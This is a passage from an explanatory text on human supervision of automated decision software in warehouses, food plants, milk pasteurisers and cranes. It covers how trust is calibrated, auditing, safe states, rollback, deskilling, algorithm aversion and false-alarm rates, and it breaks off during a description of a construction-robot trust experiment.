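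In a warehouse, software might recommend moving a worker. A manager who overrules the recommendation never learns whether the move would have helped. Suppose moving someone is right in 10 per cent of cases. The better type of software would recommend 90 per cent of the useful moves and 10 per cent of the useless ones, while the worse type would recommend 60 per cent of the useful moves and 30 per cent of the useless ones. The manager's accuracy is between the two.

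Suppose the software is the better type and the manager trusts it enough to follow it every time. In 1,000 cases, she will make 90 useful moves and 90 useless ones. Each useful move multiplies her odds that the software is the better type by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and each useless one multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or a third. A useful move and a useless one together halve the odds, so she soon loses trust in the software even though it is better than she is.

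The software also correctly recommended leaving everyone in place in 810 other cases, but she never checked them. Each check would have multiplied her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and together they would have easily outweighed the useless moves.

Once her trust falls far enough, the manager goes back to her own judgement and makes some moves that the software advises against. She then also sees when its advice to leave people in place is right, so her trust recovers and she starts following the software again. With these numbers, this cycle repeats forever if moves are right in less than about 23 per cent of cases. If they are right more often, she eventually trusts the software for good.

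Decisions about releasing food can lead to the opposite mistake. Here acting means releasing a batch, because a bad batch on sale may lead to complaints, whereas nobody learns whether a destroyed batch was sound. Suppose 99 per cent of batches are sound. Better software might clear 99 per cent of sound batches and 10 per cent of bad ones, while worse software might clear 95 per cent of sound batches and 30 per cent of bad ones.

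A manager who follows the worse software for 1,000 batches will release about 940 sound ones and three bad ones. Her odds that the software is better rise by only about 4 per cent with each sound batch she releases, but together the 940 outweigh the three bad ones. The best evidence against the software is in the 50 or so sound batches she destroyed, each of which would have divided her odds by five if she had tested it.

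De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when a machine is worse and acting is usually right, the supervisor may either reach the correct conclusion or become permanently convinced that the machine is better, depending on which cases she happens to see early. In the food example, the risk of this mistake arises when more than about 89 per cent of batches are sound.

A supervisor who is forced to follow the machine still sees only what happens when it recommends acting, so in the model she can end up rejecting a good machine or trusting a bad one. Enforcement alone might not give a firm such as Amazon the accuracy figures it wants. But a supervisor who always follows her own judgement, and compares the machine's advice with the outcome afterwards, learns whether her judgement or the machine's is better.

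The model can explain overrides without assuming prejudice against machines, as de Véricourt points out in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*. Prejudice can still make things worse, because a supervisor who gives extra weight to the machine's errors may permanently reject a machine that is better than she is, though a strong enough bias also keeps her from accepting a worse one.

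The results are mathematical and describe the very long run. They assume that the machine's accuracy never changes and that its errors are independent of the supervisor's, which the bone and maths examples make doubtful. Feedback at work is also poorer than in the model. A manager who moves a worker sees the shift's output but not what it would have been without the move, and many people who find bone in their food never complain.

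However, real supervisors may use their evidence better. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the supervisor eventually learns the truth if she also updates properly on how often the machine agrees with her in cases she can't verify, or if she sees the outcome of every case, whether or not she acts.

### Recovering the missing evidence

Few firms can check every outcome, but they can check a sample or create cases where they already know the answer.

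| Method | What the firm does | Main cost | What it may not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records the software's recommendations without following them | Staff still make every decision, so any benefit has to wait | What would have happened if staff had followed the advice |
| Random enforcement | Follows the software in randomly chosen cases or shifts | Some bad recommendations take effect | Slow effects, such as staff losing skills |
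| Random audits | Examines a random sample of cases thoroughly | Labour, and sometimes destroyed goods | Very rare errors, and faults that the auditors miss |
| Seeded faults | Hides known faults among ordinary items | Preparing and tracking the faults, which might reach a customer | How well people find other kinds of fault |
| Test pieces | Sends an object of known size and material through a detector | Staff time and short interruptions | Failures between tests, and contaminants of other shapes or materials |

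Shadow running works best when the firm can check the software's recommendations against facts that those recommendations don't affect. For example, a food plant can compare them with laboratory tests for dangerous bacteria, because a recommendation doesn't change whether a batch is contaminated. But if warehouse software recommends moving a worker and the manager leaves him where he is, nobody can observe the output that the move would have produced.

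Random enforcement can fill this gap, but it may take many shifts. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level, a firm needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² shifts in each group. If output typically varies by 10 per cent from shift to shift and enforcement changes it by 2 per cent, the firm needs 400 shifts with enforcement and 400 without. One warehouse running two shifts a day would need 400 days. Fifty similar warehouses could finish in eight days, but a trial that short might fall in an unusual week.

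A food plant can test a random sample of the batches it was going to destroy, since it can't release batches at random when a manager thinks they are unsafe. Testing takes laboratory time but puts no customer at risk, and it provides the evidence that the manager in the food example never saw.

Audits should also cover food that the software passes. If *n* random audits find no errors, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, the same limit as for accident-free crane overrides. At an error rate of *e*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A limit of about 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 audits without an error and cost £1,500 at 50p an audit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 and cost £15,000.

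Software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 trays may still miss a large share of bone fragments. If 2 in every 1,000 trays contain bone, software that misses half of the fragments has about that error rate. The 3,000 clean audits would only just rule out a rate that high.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors find every fault. If they miss a quarter of them, 3,000 audits count as only 2,250, and the limit rises to about 1 in 750. The trays must be chosen at random, too. Supervisors who pick suspicious-looking trays may find more bone, but they can't use the result to estimate how much the software misses across the line.

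Seeded faults can show how good the auditors and reviewers are. At airports, for example, the X-ray system inserts fake threats into images of real bags, as Cymek describes. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 seeded faults, so the observed miss rate *m* is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. With *n* faults, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

[*m* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

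where *z* is 1.96. This runs from about 14 to 40 per cent, so the reviewer could be missing one fault in seven or two in five. With 160 seeded faults and the same miss rate, the interval would narrow to between 19 and 32 per cent.

A plant can also use seeded faults to test whether two checks are independent. Suppose it sends the same 400 faults through both and each misses 40. If the checks are independent, about four faults should get past both. If 25 do, the checks share a weakness, and the plant should look at what those 25 have in common.

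Seeding also makes faults more common, which may make reviewers more alert. Adding 40 fragments to 10,000 trays that already contain 20 would triple the number of faults. The measured miss rate might therefore understate the share of faults that reviewers miss on days without seeding.

A plant has a stronger case for using seeded faults to measure its reviewers than to improve their detection. Of seven remedies that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes, only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

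Test pieces check the machine rather than the reviewer. For a metal detector, the piece is usually a small metal ball of known diameter in a plastic holder, which staff send down the line with the food. They generally use separate balls of iron or ordinary steel, stainless steel, and a metal such as brass, because the detector responds to each differently. The test should continue until the piece lands in the reject bin, because a detector can sound an alarm and still let the pack through.

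A typical metal detector is least sensitive at the centre of its opening, so a test ball may trigger it near the edge but not in the middle. A ball has the same profile from every side, but a thin wire can produce a much weaker signal in some orientations. A detector that finds a 2-millimetre ball may therefore miss a longer piece of thinner wire.

How often a plant should test its detector depends on how much food it is prepared to have in doubt. If a line runs 3,000 trays an hour and staff test the detector hourly, a failed test puts up to 3,000 trays in question. Testing every half-hour cuts that to 1,500 but interrupts the line twice as often. On the chicken line, the plant would also need to test its X-ray machine with real bone, because a steel ball shows up much more clearly than a thin splinter of bone.

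## Stopping, holding and undoing a wrong decision

When a food plant's metal detector misses a test piece, the line is still running and nobody knows how many packs have gone through since the detector failed. Staff have to put the line into a safe state, hold everything it has produced since the last successful test, correct the fault, verify the repair and only then restart. Staff in a warehouse or on a building site need to follow the same sequence when they find that their software is wrong, although some of the steps can be much harder there.

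### Choosing the safe state in advance

A safe state is the condition a process goes into when nobody can rely on a decision, such as stopped, diverted or held.

| Process | Usual safe state | Cost | When it isn't safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse staffing | Leave workers where they are | Lost throughput | When people have to leave an area because of a hazard |
| Cooked chicken | Hold the batch in cold storage | Shelf life and storage space | When the cold store is full or too warm |
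| Milk pasteurising | Send the milk back for reheating | Energy and time | When the valve leaks or sticks |
| Crane lift | Set the load down in a clear area | Delay | When there is no clear area within reach |

A firm has to choose the safe state before anything goes wrong, partly because that state may need equipment. For example, a plant can't hold 6,000 chilled packs if it has cold storage for only 2,000. A supervisor who has to choose during a breakdown will also have little time and poor information while a lorry waits outside.

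Even if nobody has chosen a safe state for a program, it will still respond to a fault in some way. For example, if a temperature probe fails and the program keeps reusing its last reading of 76°C, it will go on releasing chicken. A programmer could make it hold the batch instead, but someone has to think of that failure first.

Neither stopping a crane mid-lift nor lowering its load is always safe. Stopping leaves several tonnes hanging, and wind can still swing the load or soft ground give way under the crane. Lowering the load is usually better, unless there is a railway or an occupied building underneath. If two cranes share a load, stopping only one can shift weight onto the other. Planners therefore need to identify places along the route where the crew can set the load down, and postpone the lift if part of the route has none.

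### Holding everything since the last good check

The number of packs to hold is the line's speed multiplied by the time since the detector last passed a test. At 6,000 packs an hour, a failed test puts up to 6,000 packs on hold if staff test hourly and 1,500 if they test every 15 minutes. If the detector is equally likely to fail at any moment, about half of the held packs will have gone through while it still worked, but the plant can't tell which ones. Running all the held packs through a working detector takes an hour of line time if tests are hourly and 15 minutes if they are every 15 minutes.

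The cheapest interval depends on what a test costs and what it costs to deal with the held packs. Let *k* be the cost of a test, *T* the hours between tests, *R* the packs per hour, *λ* the number of detector failures per hour and *h* the cost of dealing with one held pack. If failures are rare, then

cost per hour = *k* ÷ *T* + *λRTh*

which is lowest when *T* = √(*k* ÷ *λRh*). Suppose a test costs £5 and the detector fails once in 1,000 hours. If rechecking a pack costs 5p, the cheapest interval is about four hours. If the plant has to throw the packs away at £1 each, it is about 55 minutes.

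The formula leaves out packs that reach customers before the next test. If the detector fails that test, the plant has to recall those packs, which costs far more than holding them on site. The plant can avoid recalls by keeping each pack until the detector passes the next test, but a long interval between tests then delays every delivery. Even two passed tests don't prove that the detector worked throughout the time between them, because a loose connection can fail and recover.

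A missed check raises a similar problem. Food Safety News (2018) gives the example of an employee who should take the temperature of raw ground beef every hour but misses one reading. The beef may be safe, but the plant has no reading for that hour to help show it. Schaffner, quoted in the article, says a company with several monitoring points along the line may still be able to prove that the product is safe.

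When software wrongly releases a batch, the last good check may have been an audit weeks earlier. Unless the plant has recorded which version of the software decided on each batch and what data it used, it has to treat every batch since that audit as suspect and hold them all.

### Corrective action in US food plants

US food rules turn this sequence into legal duties. Meat and poultry plants must use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The plant identifies the steps at which it can control a hazard and sets a critical limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Newslow and Schmidt, in *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Points (HACCP)*, call any failure to meet a critical limit a deviation. A deviation indicates that the plant may have produced unsafe food, so the plant must respond immediately and review its plan.

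The US rule on corrective actions in meat and poultry plants, 9 CFR 417.3, requires the plant to write down in advance what it will do after a deviation and who will do it. The response must eliminate the cause, bring the process back under control, prevent a recurrence and keep harmful product out of commerce.

Suppose an oven's conveyor speeds up and chicken comes out at 68°C instead of the 74°C in the plant's plan. Staff hold all the chicken cooked since the last good reading and find a worn speed controller. They replace it, check the temperature of several pieces to confirm that the oven works, and add an alarm for belt speed. Cooking the held chicken again straight away might save it, unless it has been warm for so long that bacteria may have produced toxins that heat doesn't destroy.

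*Principle #5*, a University of Florida (UF/IFAS) training presentation, lists the steps in much the same order. Staff stop the line if feasible, adjust the process, record their actions and then decide what to do with the product. Leaving that decision until last works only if someone has already separated the product from everything else.

If the HACCP plan doesn't cover a deviation, the plant must separate and hold the affected product while it reviews whether the product is fit to distribute. Someone trained in HACCP must also reassess the plan and decide whether to add the new hazard. Holding the product is a useful default for software faults, which are often unforeseen, because the plant doesn't have to understand the fault first.

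Most other food plants come under eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015). Section 117.150 requires similar steps but allows a simpler response, called a correction, to some minor problems. Food Safety Magazine gives the example of staff who find dirty equipment before start-up and clean it. They don't need to hold any food because none has touched the equipment.

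By analogy, restarting a frozen screen before the shift begins could be a correction, but changing a release threshold after the software has passed 40 batches could not, because those batches may be unsafe. Overrides can hide the difference, since a manager who overrides the same wrong recommendation 30 times has fixed 30 decisions but not their cause. The software may repeat the mistake on the night shift, when she isn't there.

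### The milk pasteuriser's diversion valve

Milk plants have long fully automated a decision that can make people seriously ill if it is wrong. In a continuous pasteuriser, milk passes through a heater and then a holding tube, which is long enough to keep even the fastest-moving milk hot for the required time, commonly 15 seconds at 72°C. A temperature sensor at the end of the tube controls a valve called a flow-diversion device. The valve sends milk forward for cooling and packing if it is hot enough, and otherwise returns it to the supply tank. An operator who feels sure that the returned milk is fine has no approved way to override the valve.

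FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model code for US states to adopt, sets out how the system must behave when parts of it fail. If the valve loses power, it must divert the milk. If the milk is too cold and the valve hasn't fully moved to the diverted position, the pumps must lose power or the plant must have an equally good safeguard. Where a belt drives the pump at variable speed, wear must slow the pump, which keeps the milk hot for longer. In the heat exchanger, where hot pasteurised milk warms incoming raw milk, the pasteurised side must be at higher pressure so that any leak flows towards the raw milk.

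The automation still depends on people to check the equipment, but not to judge the milk. The regulator tests the temperature controller and seals its setting, and nobody may remove the seal without notifying the regulator immediately. At the start of each day, the operator records the temperatures at which the valve switches to forward flow and back. The operator also compares the recording thermometer with a separate one, and must adjust the recorder if it reads higher. The regulator repeats most of the equipment tests at least every three months and whenever someone breaks a seal.

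The daily checks matter because a sensor that reads two degrees too high can cause the valve to send under-heated milk forward all day. A hypothetical plant that processes 20,000 litres an hour for 16 hours a day would have 320,000 litres in doubt after one day. If only the quarterly test could find the fault, the total could reach nearly 29 million litres, most of which people would already have drunk.

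FDA also provides for equipment breakdowns when no inspector is available. A trained and authorised plant employee can test the equipment and fit a temporary seal, but needs the regulator's permission each time and must report how much milk the plant processes under that seal. The regulator must retest the equipment within ten working days. If the equipment fails, the regulator may recall all the milk from that period. The plant can therefore keep running, but it must know exactly which milk it processed under the temporary seal.

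Software can be controlled in the same way. The Alabama Administrative Code requires a computer that runs these safety functions to meet set criteria before access to its program is sealed. With the program sealed, an engineer can't secretly change the diversion temperature in the code while leaving the cabinet seal intact.

It is acceptable to give the operator no override here for several reasons. Temperature and time are good measures of whether the process has killed the dangerous bacteria, and the operator is unlikely to know anything that would show under-heated milk to be safe. Sending under-heated milk forward could make thousands of people ill, while reheating safe milk uses a little energy and perhaps spoils some of the flavour. The system can also always return to a safe state by sending the milk round again.

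Public health data are consistent with this approach, but they don't show how much the valve contributed. According to FDA, milk caused 25 per cent of US disease outbreaks from infected food and contaminated water in 1938, and now causes less than 1 per cent. Healthier herds, cleaner equipment and better refrigeration presumably helped too.

Running without an override would be harder to justify for software that releases chicken by combining images, supplier records and past test results. An inspector couldn't test it at a single temperature and then trust it in every other case, and a manager might well know something that isn't in the data. The plant could still copy part of the milk design by forbidding only the overrides that release a held batch.

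### The crane load limiter

A crane's load limiter also acts without waiting for a person, but it can't send the load round again. It estimates the weight on the hook, often from the pressure in the cylinder that supports the boom, and calculates the radius from the boom's length and angle. It compares the weight with the load chart for the crane's set-up, which includes the counterweight and the position of the stabilising legs.

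The crane in the opening example is lifting a 7-tonne load. It can carry 10 tonnes at a radius of 12 metres but only 6 tonnes at 18 metres. If its capacity falls steadily between those points, it can carry the load out to 16.5 metres. A limiter set to act at full capacity would stop the operator from moving the load beyond that radius, but would normally still allow movements that reduce the danger, such as bringing the load closer or setting it down.

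Cranes have an override because the load limiter can fail or block the only movement that would make the load safe. A broken sensor might report an overload that isn't there and leave the load hanging over a road. Crews may also need to make movements during assembly or maintenance that the limiter would normally prevent. But if the override is easy to reach, operators can use it to finish a lift that is too heavy. Since its 2010 edition, EN 13000, the European standard for mobile cranes, has therefore required the switch for a full override to be outside the operator's cab and the crane to move more slowly while the override is on.

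US construction rules don't require an automatic stop on cranes. Under 29 CFR 1926.1416, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces it, most cranes made after 29 March 2003 with a capacity above 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes) need at least one of a load-weighing device, an indicator or a limiter. An indicator can warn the operator but leaves the decision to a person, so cranes that comply with the rule may differ considerably in how much of the decision they leave to the operator.

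If the load indicator breaks, the crane may keep working for a limited time, generally up to 30 days, while the crew gets the load's weight from a source that the industry recognises, such as the load's manufacturer. The rules are stricter for a separate group of safety devices, which includes the horn. If one of these fails, OSHA (2011), the US workplace safety regulator, requires the operator to stop safely and allows no alternative. The difference makes sense because a crew can look up a load's weight in paperwork, but paperwork can't replace a horn when someone is standing in the way.

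Operators have to verify the weight even when everything works. Under OSHA's rules, they can get it from a reliable source beforehand or begin hoisting and read it from the crane's device. If the reading is above 75 per cent of the crane's capacity at the longest radius of the lift, they must stop and confirm the weight another way. For a lift that ends at a radius of 18 metres, the threshold on the example crane is 4.5 tonnes. The 7-tonne load would exceed that threshold while it was still close to the crane, long before the limiter would activate.

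A limiter also protects only against overloads it can calculate, and the load chart assumes that the crane stands on a firm, level base. In August 2015, two mobile cranes on floating pontoons toppled onto houses in the Dutch town of Alphen aan den Rijn while lifting a bridge section. The Dutch Safety Board found that the combination of cranes and pontoons was not stable enough for the lift. The critical decision was the lifting plan, which the crew could not safely undo once the bridge section was in the air.

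### One faulty rule at many sites

A mistake in shared software affects every site that uses it, so it can put far more food in doubt than one supervisor's error. If 50 plants each make 60 batches a day and the fault takes two days to find, the software will have made decisions about 6,000 batches by then. The company then has to work out which of them the fault affected.

A staged rollout reduces the number of batches put in doubt by a faulty version. The company installs the new version at one plant, waits, extends it to five and then to all 50. If the fault shows up within two days at the first plant, 120 batches are in doubt.

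A trial can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects one batch in 5,000, a two-week trial at one plant covers 840 batches and has only about a 15 per cent chance of including an affected one. Two more weeks at five plants cover 4,200 batches and raise the chance to 57 per cent for that stage. Even when a trial includes an affected batch, somebody has to notice that the decision was wrong. The first plant must also resemble the others, because a trial at a site that makes only fresh chicken can't reveal a fault in the rule for frozen chicken.

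A rate limit caps how much the software can do without a person's approval. For example, staffing software might be free to move up to ten workers an hour and need approval for any more. If a fault makes it move people constantly and managers take two hours to notice, it will have made at most 20 moves. The limit can get in the way on an unusually busy day, when 30 moves might be right, so managers need a quick way to raise it. In food release, the limit should apply to releases and not to holds, because a sudden run of holds may be caused by a faulty oven as well as by faulty software.

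Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software or an earlier way of working. Amazon's product team did something like this when it disabled enforcement of its staffing software at one warehouse. To roll back quickly, a firm must keep the old version working and connected to current data. Rollback may also bring back the problem the new version was meant to solve.

Rollback restores the earlier rule but doesn't undo the results of the faulty one. Moved workers can walk back, though this takes time, and a shop can sell excess stock later. A plant that has already shipped affected chicken still has to trace and recall it. Before restarting a corrected version, the firm can run it on the cases that exposed the fault, and then in shadow mode alongside the old process. Passing the old cases alone is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, because a programmer can correct those and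 leave similar ones wrong.

### Going back to manual work

Switching software off is safe only if people can do the job without it. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined a higher degree as doing more within one stage of a decision or also handling a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

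Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau. This measure is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent order. The average was 0.51 for routine performance with working automation and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. More automation also tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of what the system was doing, although those results varied a lot between experiments.

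The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also helps to choose or carry out an action. The averages in these experiments were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommend leaving them some part in that choice wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. For a warehouse, this is a reason to prefer software that shows managers where queues are building up, rather than software that moves the workers itself.

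Kendall's tau measures the order of results, not their size, so a score of −0.90 could reflect a consistent but small loss. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that predictions from experimental data of this kind hold in complex workplaces. A crane cab, with one operator and a few controls, may resemble the experiments more closely than a warehouse with hundreds of people does.

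These experiments mostly test whether people can take over suddenly, rather than whether their skills fade over months. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the introduction, which suggests that firms shouldn't assume long-serving staff will keep their skills.

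Practice is the obvious remedy. A warehouse could have managers plan one shift in 20 without the software. If it chose those shifts at random, it could also test the software by comparing them with the other shifts. A food plant can practise by tracing and holding a batch it knows is sound. Crane crews can rehearse taking over from a failed limiter with a light load close to the ground, where a mistake would do little harm.

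## How trust in automated advice is built and lost

Practice can prepare staff to take over from software, but they still have to judge when it needs checking. That judgement depends partly on how much they trust the software.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is an attitude, such as a manager's belief that her staffing software is usually right. Reliance is behaviour, such as a manager following a recommendation or a crane operator not looking under the hook because no alarm has sounded. Reliability is how often the system has been right. A manager who distrusts the software may still follow it all day because she has no time to do anything else, and another who trusts it may override it to keep her own area fully staffed.

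Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches how often it is right in the case at hand. Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh (2023), in *The Importance of Situational Awareness in Future Construction Work*, call too much reliance overtrust and too little undertrust. If software is right 70 per cent of the time and a manager is right only 60 per cent of the time in the same cases, calibrated trust means she should always follow the software. Following it in a random 70 per cent of cases, and her own judgement in the rest, would make her right only 67 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6).

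The words "in the case at hand" matter because software is rarely equally good at everything. Suppose the release software at a chicken plant correctly judges 98 per cent of fresh batches and 68 per cent of frozen ones. If nine batches in ten are fresh, it is right 95 per cent of the time overall. A supervisor who judges either kind correctly 85 per cent of the time should follow the software on fresh batches and use her own judgement on frozen ones, which makes her right 96.7 per cent of the time. She can't do that if she knows only the software's overall accuracy.

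### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments suggested that people turn against algorithms too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used that term for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well past applicants had done on the course. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some the results of 15 forecasts of their own, some both and some neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

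A forecasting model outperformed people in all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had watched it beat the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

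Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (journal version 2018), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In one experiment, 288 people predicted pupils' rankings in a maths test and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. People who could adjust by ten percentiles moved the forecasts by less than five on average. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how willing people were to use the model.

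Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a planner expects 400 orders, receives advice that there will be 500 and settles on 450, the planner has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave too little weight to all advice, but they gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to other advice.

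The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies set different tasks. Participants in the 2015 studies had to choose one method for all their remaining forecasts, often after seeing the model make mistakes, while people who receive advice can move part of the way towards it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that uncritical appreciation can lead people to defer to an algorithm against their better judgement. It also notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, so an experienced shift manager may behave quite differently from the volunteers in either set of experiments.

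Two large reviews from 2025 help show when each tendency appears. Both report effects as *d*, which is very similar to Hedges' *g*. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and the decision didn't seem to need tailoring to an individual. If either condition was not met, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives an example of each preference: people favour AI for sales forecasting but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it performs well there.

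By this account, stock-ordering software should meet less resistance than staffing software. A planner may see moving ten people as arithmetic, even though each of them sees it as a decision about them. The Amazon manager who complained that the software ignored differences between workers made a similar point. However, the researchers compared results across studies, using coders' ratings of how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the pattern.

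The second review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers. On average they were slightly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21), but the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. It was stronger in transport and public safety than in business. The two reviews seem to disagree about robots, since consumers responded worse to robots than to algorithms, while the first review found that appreciation was stronger for robots. Neither result is a good guide to how a crane crew would respond to a robot, because consumers don't have to work beside one.

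Evidence from real workplaces suggests that professionals react less strongly. The college admissions officers in the 2026 field experiment hardly reacted to which of two scores they saw. Lee and colleagues also describe research on judges in Virginia, who gave somewhat longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Over time, the judges used the scores less. An initial preference for or against an algorithm may matter less than what people learn from using it.

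### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

What people learn from a safety alarm can be discouraging even if the alarm works well. Suppose a camera system checks the area under a crane's hook, and someone is really in danger in one check out of 1,000. The system detects 99 per cent of these hazards and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would on average be:

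| | Real hazard | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| No alarm | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or 4.7 per cent, are real. In general, if *h* is the share of checks with a real hazard, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(hazard | alarm) = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

which here is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01998). Safe checks outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so even 2 per cent of them produce far more alarms than all the hazards do. Better detection barely helps, because a system that caught every hazard would still have only 4.8 per cent real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

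The alarm is still very informative. It raises the probability of a hazard 47-fold, from 0.1 to 4.7 per cent, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 98,000. If it takes ten seconds to look at the screen, the operator spends about three and a half minutes on alarms for each real hazard the system finds, which is little time to spend preventing a crushed hand. But in her daily work, she gets 20 false alarms for every real one.

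False alarms mainly affect how people respond when an alarm sounds, and people may respond late or stop responding. Zhou and Xu (2025), in *Examining Factors of Human-AI Trust*, add that people who do respond spend effort double-checking, which can distract them from the job. An operator who knows that an alarm misses hazards has a reason to keep looking for them herself, so misses mainly change what people do when the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the two kinds of error among 32 students who carried out a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system. False alarms hurt overall performance more. They affected both the students' response to alarms and their reliance on the aid when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to affect only their reliance.

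Operators also see far more false alarms than misses. The example has 1,998 false alarms and one miss, which may go unnoticed if the person under the hook walks away in time. Operators will therefore judge the system mostly by its false alarms, although the miss could do more harm than all of them.

Designers often set alarm thresholds low because a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm. In doing so, they assume that people respond equally well however many alarms they hear. The share of accidents an alarm helps prevent is its detection rate multiplied by the share of real alarms people act on in time. If operators acted on only 60 per cent of real alarms, a system that detects 99 per cent of hazards would prevent about 59 per cent of accidents. In a system with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 47 per cent of alarms would be real. If operators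 acted on 95 per cent of those real alarms, the system would prevent about 86 per cent of accidents. These response rates are hypothetical, and a site would have to measure its own before raising a threshold.

### Experiments on simulated building sites

Zhou and Xu tested how false alarms affect trust in a crane alarm. They asked 24 students to move objects with a remote-controlled toy tower crane, 132 centimetres tall, while a tablet played video from a simulated monitoring system. After each alarm, the student checked on the screen whether a worker was under the hook, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10. Each student heard six alarms in each of three sessions. A third of the alarms were false for 12 of the students, and two-thirds were false for the other 12.

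Average trust was 7.1 in the group with fewer false alarms and 5.1 in the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the students' gender nor their prior attitude to such technology had a detectable effect, although a sample of 24 could easily miss a moderate one. The experiment doesn't show how many alarms an operator would ignore, because the students had to check every one. It also included no misses to compare with the false alarms.

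Even the worse of these two systems was much better than the one in the calculation. With 99 per cent detection and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, two-thirds of alarms are false if one check in 100 involves a real hazard, and 95 per cent are false if only one in 1,000 does. At the lower rate, a student would hear an average of about 21 alarms for each real hazard, so a session of a few minutes can't reproduce that experience.

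People may also respond more slowly to warnings they have no reason to doubt. *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024) describes a simulator in which participants operated construction equipment and pressed a brake pedal whenever they heard a warning. Their reactions slowed as the warnings repeated. Even a short delay could matter, because a machine reversing at 5 kilometres an hour travels about 70 centimetres in half a second. Habituation is different from distrust, so a site can't cure it just by making alarms more accurate. It may need fewer alarms.

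Chang and colleagues studied how an accident affects trust. In their virtual-reality experiment, 36 students laid bricks with a lifting robot's help while drones inspected the work and delivered mortar. Each student completed three sessions of about seven minutes. In the second, one drone struck the student and another struck a virtual co-worker. The collision was harmless, but students could hear the blades as a drone approached, according to Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming*. In the third session, the researchers offered extra pay for laying 25 blocks in the seven minutes.

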